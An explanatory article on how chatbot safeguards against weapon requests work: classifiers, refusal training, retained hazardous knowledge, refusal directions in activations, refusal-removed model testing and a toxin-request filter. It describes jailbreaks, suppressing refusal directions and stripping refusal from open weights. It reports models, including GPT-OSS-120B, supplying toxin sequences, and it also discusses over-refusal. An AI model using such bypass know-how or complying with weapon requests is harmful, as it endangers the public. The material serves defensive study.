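# Filters around language models and why chatbots refuse weapon-making requests

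## How a chatbot comes to hold dangerous knowledge and to withhold it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. These models can explain a great deal of biology, chemistry and physics, so people worry that someone will use one to help build a weapon, especially a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) one. The companies behind the leading chatbots respond in part with filters, which are checks that operate outside the model's own process of writing replies and can stop or redirect an exchange.

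Chatbots refuse weapon-making requests both because developers train the models to refuse and because filters stop exchanges that a model would otherwise have completed. A model trained this way writes a refusal as it writes any other reply and needs no filter to do so, though many people believe that filters are the only cause and that the model alone would answer anything. Neither refusal training nor filtering removes the knowledge, which stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that hold whatever the model has learned.

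The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, likewise separates safeguards built into the model's parameters from external ones that act during use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, states that built-in safeguards are limited because safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place.

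### Where the knowledge comes from

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that takes the most computation. Developers run an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, through the model and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next word. A model can predict the next word of a virology paper more easily if its weights encode some virology, so the adjustments lead it to learn virology, along with cookery, case law and everything else the text covers.

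In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly draws those capabilities out in a form people can use. They use GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to show how little text a model may need to gain a capability. It was trained on English documents, some of which happened to contain a little French, and researchers could get basic French out of it.

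Most leading developers do some filtering of their training text to keep dangerous material out. Dangerous biology is hard to filter because it does not come in separate documents and is largely dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on training models in such subjects, points out that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword rules nor cruder cuts separate them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model can gain a worrying capability from a combination of training documents that each look harmless.

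*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows how that can happen, using harmless hidden facts in place of dangerous ones. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and a place identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". They hid five cities this way, with about 5,000 statements for each. No statement named the hidden city, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so the model could not simply guess a city near one of them. When asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there, the model gave the right answers (Paris, France and so on) more often than the baseline, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call the ability unreliable, and in a companion task the model failed to learn some of the mathematical functions they had hidden. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now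 several generations old, and GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared them.

Procedures, too, seem to come from many documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how much each pretraining document had influenced a model's answers. Documents that helped with one reasoning question tended to help with others that called for the same procedure on different numbers, as one would expect if the model had absorbed a method from many places. For factual recall, the influential documents changed more from question to question.

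The experiments used city distances and sums, which are very different from laboratory work. They support the claim that no single document needs to contain the whole recipe, but they don't show how complete a recipe a model could assemble from scattered parts. That surely varies with the model and the weapon.

Researchers disagree about whether a model needs dangerous knowledge in order to withhold it well. *Mark, Don't Erase* found that models refused more precisely when they retained more of the hazardous subject, which makes sense if it takes some expertise to tell dangerous questions from similar harmless ones. Rathi and Radford's results point the other way. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and found that models trained on text stripped of medicine responded better to refusal training than models trained on all of the text. Their largest model had only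 1.8 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, since refusing a whole subject is easier to learn than refusing only the dangerous parts of it.

### One request through the layers

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a chatbot for a working method for making a biological weapon. Details differ between companies and between models from the same company, but the request goes through roughly the same stages.

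Before the model writes anything, an input classifier scores how likely the request is to be harmful. This machine-learned filter is usually much smaller than the chatbot's own model. If the score is high enough, the exchange can end there. On Anthropic's Claude chatbots, the checks also cover stored memory, attached files and web search results, according to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A companion page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, says the company is also factoring in "account trust signals".

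When a request gets through, the model receives it along with a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the company loads into every conversation and usually hides from the user. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an explainer from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites research in which an instruction as simple as "ignore harmful requests" reduced harmful output. A system prompt changes what the model is likely to write but cannot stop an exchange, so the model itself still produces any refusal that results.

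The model then replies. After pretraining, developers trained it further so that it would probably refuse requests like this one. For a plain request to a leading chatbot, the process normally ends here, with a few sentences of polite refusal.

If a user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past safeguards, and the model starts to answer, a further check can still stop the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built, called an exchange classifier. It reads the reply together with the request and scores the text a batch of tokens at a time while the model is still writing. If the score crosses a set threshold, the reply breaks off at that point. Checks of this kind have to be fast, or the user is kept waiting. OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide what to send to a slower, more thorough safety model. It sometimes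 lets the slower check run without holding up the reply, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how the large developers screen their traffic.

When a filter blocks a biology answer, OpenAI also starts an automated review, brings in human reviewers when needed, and can suspend the account, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. Anthropic also runs classifiers on exchanges after they happen, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. Such reviews can detect repeated probing that looks unremarkable one message at a time. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to define an abusive pattern without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research.

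Engineers call this stacking of safeguards defence in depth, and its value depends on the layers failing independently. If two layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. In practice the misses are always somewhat related, because an attacker will keep looking for a prompt that gets past both layers.

### What the user sees

A refusal written by the model is ordinary text. It may give reasons or offer a safer kind of help, and it varies from one attempt to the next. Software that calls the model directly receives it like any other reply, with nothing marking it as a refusal. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals separately from those its classifiers trigger.

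When a filter blocks a request, the response data shows it. In the sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply is empty, the stop reason is "refusal", another field gives the policy area, and the counters show 412 input tokens and no output tokens. Anthropic still bills the customer for such a block if it falls in the biology category, to discourage people from testing its filters at scale. When a block comes partway through a reply, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

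The user may see none of this. An application has to display something after a filter blocks content, and Google notes in its guidance for developers that most popular chatbots show a canned apology in the model's voice. Users can therefore mistake a filter's block for the model's own refusal. It is also a common mistake to attribute every refusal to a filter.

The remaining possibility is a fallback, in which the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model, on the reasoning that a weaker model can give less help to a would-be attacker. Claude's apps show a notice when this happens and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. OpenAI sometimes leaves the choice to the user, with a button that sends the same request to a faster and less capable model. The person may still get a good answer, or the second model may also refuse.

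A single refusal reveals little about the layers behind it. If the input classifier blocks a request, testers can't tell whether the model would have refused on its own. A refusal by the model likewise doesn't show whether the output check would have caught the answer. To separate the causes, testers have to remove a layer and repeat the request.

### Rare requests and false alarms

A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, then scores each new exchange. The filter acts on every exchange that scores above a threshold the company chooses. Some harmless exchanges will score above the threshold, and these are called false positives. A false negative is a harmful exchange that scores below it. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches.

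Suppose a filter screens 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.05% as the rate at which one system refused harmless queries over a month of traffic. The other figures are assumptions. The filter would raise 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about 1.9% of its alarms would be real.

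The general rule needs three quantities. Let p be the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the recall, and f the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags. The share of alarms that are real, which statisticians call precision, is then

(p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is far smaller than f, as it is here, this is close to p × r / f. Better recall hardly helps, because even if the filter caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the company would have to cut false positives from 5,000 to about 95, a fiftyfold reduction in a rate that is already one in two thousand.

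Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the rates in the other two rows are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| As in the example | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
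| Lower | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches four more harmful exchanges and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed exchange could do. It would be absurd for abusive language, but a company might reasonably accept it for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, at least until it has a better classifier.

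Cunningham and colleagues used two classifiers in sequence and set their thresholds differently. They based the threshold of the second, which makes the final decision, on the rate of false alarms they would accept, setting it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The first classifier uses less compute, and they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It flagged about 10% of all traffic. On 10 million exchanges that would be a million flags, too many for any company to block, but a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to the second for a closer check.

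A company can reduce both errors together only by improving the classifier. Anthropic did this in August 2026 by rewriting the rules behind one of its biology filters and retraining the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, while the filter still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests.

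It is well known in medicine and security that when a test looks for something rare, many of its alarms can be false even if the test is accurate, and researchers have begun to apply this to language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitoring systems, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic. In every 100 queries, a detector that is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless ones would then flag about 7 malicious queries and 9 harmless ones, so 44% of its alarms would be real. "Malicious" is a broad category there. Serious weapon requests must be far rarer, so a smaller share of the alarms for them would be real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures a similar problem in detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked attacks above harmless activity 88% of the time, a respectable score,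 but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, by the paper's calculation, only one alert in 250 would be real.

Blocking a reply because a request has a 2% chance of being harmful mildly annoys the user. Suspending accounts on the same evidence would punish about fifty innocent people for every guilty one, so companies have good reason to review a flag further before penalizing anyone.

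False alarms are also more common for some kinds of harmless request than others. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of the harmless cases that the researchers classed as hard. For a biology filter, the hard cases are requests from people who work with pathogens and toxins, so the rate among virologists can be far higher than the average of 0.05% across all traffic. Classifiers can also respond to features unrelated to harm. *Input/output filtering*, an introduction by the AI safety education organisation BlueDot Impact, cites a finding that Perspective API, a widely used scorer of online comments, was more likely to rate a text as toxic if it was in German.

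## A model that refuses with no filter around it

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it easy to see what a model does without a filter. When a person runs one on their own machine, software generates text from the weights and no company's classifier reads the exchange, so any refusal has to come from the model's training.

Apertus 1.5 is a good case to study because its developers published almost everything about how they made it. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led the project and released two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, the training stages and the safety tests. People must accept a usage policy before downloading the models, but this doesn't install a filter.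 The default system prompt gives the model's name and developer and mentions that it can take images and audio, but contains no instruction to refuse anything.

The models refuse harmful requests even without a filter. On HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, direct requests succeeded against the smaller model only 1.3% of the time. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded 31.5% of the time, which is a high rate when no filter exists to catch what the model fails to refuse. Xu and colleagues consider the models' limited abilities a more important defence against misuse than their refusals.

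### Training a model to refuse

A pretrained model might continue a question about poisons with an answer, more questions or a forum argument, depending on what tends to follow such questions in its training text. Developers turn the model into an assistant in several stages, and it learns to refuse during that process.

Developers usually start by training the model on example conversations in which an assistant replies well, adjusting the weights to make those replies more probable. The Apertus developers used 3.7 million text examples, of which only about 16,000, or 0.4%, were refusal-style safety examples. Some replies in the safety dataset they drew on refused harmless requests and others answered dangerous ones, so the developers had a second model rewrite the replies and a third check them.

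This stage did not make the models very cautious. Xu and colleagues tracked caution with the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After learning from examples, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them. Some of the prompts are reasonable to refuse, so the trend matters more than the exact rate.

Training on examples teaches a model what a good reply looks like, and preference training also teaches it what to avoid. For each request, the smaller Apertus model wrote 12 replies, and a judge model scored each one for helpfulness. Training then raised the probability of the best reply and lowered that of the worst. The larger model first had an extra round of training on about 246,000 ready-made pairs of replies. These replies came from a pool of 24 models, and a judge had rated them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and how well they followed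 instructions.

None of these ratings scored safety separately, yet refusals rose more during preference training than at any other stage. The smaller model's refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 7.6% to 79.0%. The judge may have rated refusals highly, since some requests were safety-related and the judge was a chat model that had presumably learned to refuse.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Many developers use it to teach refusal directly. The Apertus developers used it before preference training, mostly for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The larger model's refusal rate on OR-Bench still rose from 2.9% to 24.7% during this stage, which suggests that training for something else can make a model more cautious as a side effect.

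The smaller model had one more training stage, based on the developers' charter for how Apertus should behave. The model answered 8,354 safety prompts, and a judge model checked each answer against the charter and wrote feedback. Training then moved the model towards the replies it would have favoured if given that feedback. This took two hours and raised the refusal rate only slightly, to 81.5%. Refusing that many borderline requests will annoy people with ordinary questions, and the developers list over-refusal among the model's known limitations.

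### What the training does to the probabilities

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually pursue two goals at once. They seek a high reward, meaning a high score for the reply, and they try to keep the model close to where it started, so that it doesn't lose its ability to write sensible text while chasing the score. A number written β (beta) sets how much the second goal counts. Training tries to maximize

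average reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

where the divergence is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The mathematical solution is well known. For any given request,

P_trained(reply) = P_base(reply) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model's probability for a reply is therefore proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). The Apertus developers used direct preference optimization, a method that comes from rearranging this formula.

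Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and a refusal with probability 0.01. Developers then train it with β = 1 and a reward that is 10 points higher for the refusal. Z is the same for both replies and cancels when one is divided by the other:

P_trained(refusal) / P_trained(answer) = (0.01 / 0.8) × exp(10) ≈ 0.0125 × 22,026 ≈ 275

The refusal started out 80 times less likely than the harmful answer and is now about 275 times more likely. If all the other possible replies earn the same reward as the harmful answer, the model refuses about 99.6% of the time and gives the harmful answer about 0.4% of the time.

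The formula doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward. Suppose the base model's 0.8 probability for the answer consisted of 0.6 for a correct version and 0.2 for a mistaken one. If both earn the same low reward, both shrink by the same factor, and the correct version is still three times as likely as the mistaken one. Training has made the model less likely to answer without making its answers less accurate, so a model can refuse to give information it still has.

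The probability of the harmful answer also never reaches zero, because no finite reward can make the exponential zero. A jailbreak is a prompt for which the learned preference for refusing is weaker. If a prompt cut the gap from 10 to 4 and everything else stayed the same, the harmful answer would again be more likely than the refusal, by a factor of about 1.5.

Real training only approximates this solution. It stops early, and it can disturb the model's knowledge by accident because it changes weights that the model also uses for other things. It usually starts from a model that has already learned from examples, not the bare pretrained one. The effect of β depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 when training models on the models' own replies, and at that setting a reward gap of 1 has the same effect as a gap of 10 in the example.

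### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

The reward determines which replies become common, so developers can change it to teach something other than refusal, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This meant that the wording of a request could easily sway the models. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one request but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

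An all-or-nothing choice works especially badly in biology, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed procedure may be dangerous. The new method therefore judges the reply more than the request. One model scores the reply's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safer alternative scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. OpenAI calls such replies safe completions. The model should still refuse when it can't safely say anything useful, or when a user states an intention to do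 harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

As with Apertus, the model learns from examples before it is trained with a reward. OpenAI shows a model the written safety policy along with a request, and records its reasoning and reply. It then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and reply from the request alone. This stores the rules in the model's weights, so it can apply them without the policy in its prompt.

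Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained a matched pair that differed only in the safety method. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the matched models were about equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

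GPT-5's failures were milder than o3's. Among unsafe replies to the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Models graded these replies, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also preferred safe completions in a separate test on requests about illegal activity.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) builds on this idea. It criticizes safety methods centred on refusal as shallow and brittle, but its own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A model trained in any of these ways to give a safe overview of a subject may still contain the details it leaves out.

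### What a refusing model still knows

The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The test covers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model could guide anyone through making one.

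Xu and colleagues scored the test by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the four options, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. The table shows the results beside the refusal rates on OR-Bench.

| After this stage | 8B: OR-Bench refusals | 8B: WMDP score | 70B: OR-Bench refusals | 70B: WMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | no figure | 53.2% | no figure | 55.9% |
| Examples | 3.6% | 51.7% | 2.9% | 54.6% |
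| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 50.7% | 24.7% | 56.1% |
| Preference training | 79.0% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Charter | 81.5% | 53.4% | stage not used | stage not used |

The smaller model became more than twenty times as likely to refuse a borderline request, but its score on dangerous knowledge ended up almost exactly where it began. In the same report, the score of Qwen3.5 9B, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 63.7% for the pretrained version to 45.8% for the finished assistant. This drop could mean that training damaged some knowledge, or only that the assistant handles this kind of test differently. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than a high score is that it has such knowledge.

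The table compares refusals on one set of prompts with knowledge on another. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measures both on the same questions. The researchers rewrote the WMDP questions to make sense without the four options, then put each one ten times to Llama-3.1-8B and eight times to Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight chat models. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. When the models got the original multiple-choice versions, refusals almost disappeared. The models were about as accurate on the questions they had refused as on the rest, and in several subjects Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused.

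This is very direct evidence of withheld knowledge, since the model gives the right answer to a question it had refused. The low refusal rates also show that these models don't treat most WMDP questions as dangerous. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores measure a model's knowledge, and that developers also need open-ended questions to learn whether it will refuse.

Commercial models have this kind of knowledge too. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored about 82% on the biology questions and 71% on the chemistry ones. It also scored 29% on a hard test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which is closer to practical skill than WMDP is. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on that test. Amazon protects Nova 2.0 Lite with trained refusals,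 content filters and monitoring.

Amazon also commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants to measure uplift, the help a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what other sources give. The study found that the model was below Amazon's danger threshold overall but improved the scientific and technical parts of planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do that at any time, which is one reason refusal training is only one layer of a commercial system.

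### How a model represents refusal

Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depended on a single direction in these numbers, roughly a pattern that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across languages, models stopped refusing harmful requests when Arditi's team suppressed the pattern and refused harmless ones when the team added it.

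Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise disputes the single-direction account, and breaks refusal into smaller features to see how far they overlap between categories of request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusing dangerous requests with declining because the model lacks the answer. It reports that the two share a dominant direction, although findings from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. Refusal may therefore involve a general signal to decline as well as a representation of the reason.

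Recognizing harm also seems to be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can still register a request as harmful internally while a jailbreak gets it to answer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, also describes recognition and refusal as apparently separable. A filter that reads activations might therefore detect that the model has recognized harm even when it fails to refuse.

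Epifantsev and colleagues looked inside their two models to see why refusals vanished in multiple-choice tests. When questions were open, the probability of a refusal's opening word rose gradually through the layers, but when they were multiple-choice, the models selected a letter within a few middle layers and no refusal developed. In Llama, activations for questions it usually refused aligned with the refusal direction about three times as strongly in the open version as in the multiple-choice one. The multiple-choice activations looked much like those for harmless prompts.

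The researchers also tested whether the refusal direction held any of the knowledge. Removing it from Llama hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, so the direction seems to encode the decision to refuse and little of the answer. This agrees with the formula, in which training makes an answer rare without changing its content. The evidence is good for Llama but weaker for Qwen, where the signals were faint and few questions were refused. The findings may not apply to much larger models.

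If refusal is this separate from knowledge, a model should be able to lose its refusal and keep its knowledge. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusal.

### What the Apertus developers found without the refusals

For this reason, before releasing their two models, Xu and colleagues made versions with refusal removed and tested these alongside the normal ones for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testers worked by hand, holding conversations of several turns in five languages. A bad enough result could have stopped the release. The developers also gave early access to outside organizations, including Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against such weapons.

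The assessment assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker who wants to make a weapon at home and asks the model how. With refusal removed, the models produced realistic-looking recipes. None of the recipes the testers examined contained enough information to make the weapon at home, and none added to what is already on the web. The developers judged the models safe to release.

So the refusals had blocked something, but apparently nothing very useful to an attacker. This test also measures what matters better than WMDP does, because it evaluates whole answers to the requests people worry about. Its main weakness is that the developers left out biological weapons, because making them takes specialized equipment, and nuclear weapons, because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. They considered such tests important for the most capable models but not a priority for medium-sized ones like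 theirs. They also keep the detailed criteria private because these could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot easily judge how rigorous the testing was.

The result depends on the models being fairly weak. A much more capable open-weight model might write a working recipe, and its developers could not add a filter to copies people had already downloaded. They would have to rely on the model lacking the knowledge, which is the idea behind Deep Ignorance, a model trained without the dangerous texts.

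## A small input filter placed in front of 32 models

A filter can also refuse requests that a model wasn't trained to refuse. BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier for requests to design toxins, is about the simplest example of a learned filter. Quan, Hao and colleagues built it after finding that most of the 32 models they tested would try to design a toxin for anyone who asked (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 2026).

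### How often the models complied

Many toxins are proteins, and scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The researchers took 631 toxins from UniProt, a public protein database, and had a language model turn each entry into a request to design a protein with that toxin's function. They sent each request once to all 32 models, which included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

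Twenty of the models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and ten of those refused none. Only five refused more than 90%. Quan and colleagues think safety training teaches models to react to harmful language, which a string of amino acids doesn't contain. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, considered in its written reasoning whether a request was allowed, concluded that it was, and supplied a sequence.

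A model that complies may still write nonsense, so the researchers put each reply through three checks. A judge model decided whether the reply complied. Protein-prediction software tested whether the sequence resembled a natural protein, using cut-offs taken from real toxins. Another program predicted whether the sequence was toxic. A reply counted as harmful only if it passed all three checks. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%.

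| Model | Requests refused | Replies scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.2 refused two in five requests but scored no better than DeepSeek-V3, which refused none. Llama-2-13B almost never refused, but it was too weak to write a convincing toxin. Roughly the same was true of nine of the 32 models, and a more capable successor that refused as rarely would score much worse.

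The researchers credit Claude Opus 4.6's perfect record to its safety training, but testers can reach this model only through an online service, where a filter may also have stopped some of the requests. When the researchers tried to use the same model to judge whether sequences were toxic, it refused 99% of the questions, which they attributed to "safety filtering".

The harm scores are also only predictions, because nobody made any of the proteins. An attacker could look up the original toxins in the same public database, although about four-fifths of the sequences that passed the first two checks were not near-copies of any known toxin in it. The results are good evidence that the models lacked refusals, but much weaker evidence that they would make an attacker more capable.

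### From a prompt to a risk score

BioSafe-Guard is an input classifier with 340 million parameters. Nearly all of them belong to BioLinkBERT-large, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers. BioLinkBERT-large turns a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the prompt is about, and doesn't write replies.

A linear layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, along with a constant. The sum can be any size, so a function called the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

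risk score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the vector, w holds the weights and b is the constant. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. The system refuses any request that scores above the threshold of 0.5 and passes the rest to the chatbot unchanged.

The researchers trained the filter on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts, none of which appear among the 631 test requests. The penalty was −log(score) for each toxin prompt and −log(1 − score) for each harmless one. A toxin prompt that scores 0.9 has a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3, so training penalizes confident mistakes most. Training adjusts the weights of both the language model and the linear layer.

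To check the method, the researchers split the 600 prompts into five parts, trained the filter on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.992. They then trained the final version on all 600 prompts.

The filter blocked 624 of the 631 toxin requests and 3 of 300 harmless ones. It reads only the request, so it blocks the same ones whichever model is behind it. With the filter in place, Gemini 3 Flash's share of harmful replies fell from 50.7% to 0.5%, and no other model had a higher share. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.2% of the toxin requests by itself, but with the filter a user would see 98.9% of them refused, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

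The researchers screened requests instead of replies because running protein-prediction software on every reply would be too slow for a chatbot, and models that only read text are poor at recognizing a dangerous sequence. They asked five language models whether Gemini 3 Flash's outputs were genuine threats. Of the 320 outputs that had passed all three checks, the best model identified 56, and the other four identified at most 4 each.

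### How far to trust the result

Three false alarms in 300 are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate for requests like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%. About two-thirds of the test requests were harmful, but almost none are in real traffic, so most of the filter's alarms there would be false even if the rate were 0.3%.

A filter that blocks few prompts in a small harmless set can still block many other harmless questions. For comparison, the researchers trained BERT-large, a general language model of the same size, on the same 600 examples. It blocked only 0.7% of the harmless protein prompts, slightly fewer than BioSafe-Guard. But with this filter in front of Gemini 3 Flash, the chatbot's score on a biology exam fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. The chatbot itself had not changed, so the filter must have been blocking about two in five exam questions. With BioSafe-Guard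 the score fell only to 93.2%, which suggests that it rarely blocks ordinary biology questions, though exam questions are not the same as real users' prompts.

The filter also covers a very narrow subject. This is probably why 600 examples were enough, but it is therefore unclear how the filter would treat a request about a virus or a nerve agent.

A classifier could also do well on this test largely by noticing the vocabulary of toxins. The harmful and harmless prompts came from the same database and were produced with the same instructions, and the researchers made sure that the harmless test prompts did not mention toxins or pathogens. The filter's mistakes are consistent with this concern. All seven harmful requests it missed described toxins that scientists also study for ordinary purposes, such as treating diabetes or dissolving blood clots, and their wording resembled that of legitimate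 protein design. Five of the seven scored below 0.02, so lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have caught only two more. One of the false alarms was a request about a protein from tick saliva that researchers study as a way to prevent clotting.

Quan and colleagues tested this by rewording 50 of the toxin requests in four ways. BioSafe-Guard caught between 80% and 96% of them, depending on the rewording. A similar filter built on a general language model caught only 54% on the hardest set, so biomedical pretraining seems to help with more than vocabulary. Some models' trained refusals were far less robust to rewording. GPT-5's share of harmful replies on these 50 requests rose from 2% to between 40% and 52%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at zero.

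*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a set of prompts with fewer such clues. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 biology prompts by hand, varying their length, tone and directness so that alarming words would not reveal which ones a model should refuse. A model should answer 144 of them, including some close to dangerous topics. The benchmark measures whether chatbots refuse, but its prompts would be a harder test for a filter than 300 unrelated protein designs.

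### Word lists, fixed categories and written policies

The oldest filters are word lists, which block any text containing a forbidden term. They need little computation and are predictable, but a list that blocks the name of a nerve agent also blocks a doctor asking how to treat someone exposed to it. Lists of dangerous chemicals also miss any compound that nobody has added. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the compound and the requested action separately. Software compares the compound with official registries and known drugs and poisons, while a small language model classifies the request as seeking a description, safety advice, a way to make something or a way to obtain it.

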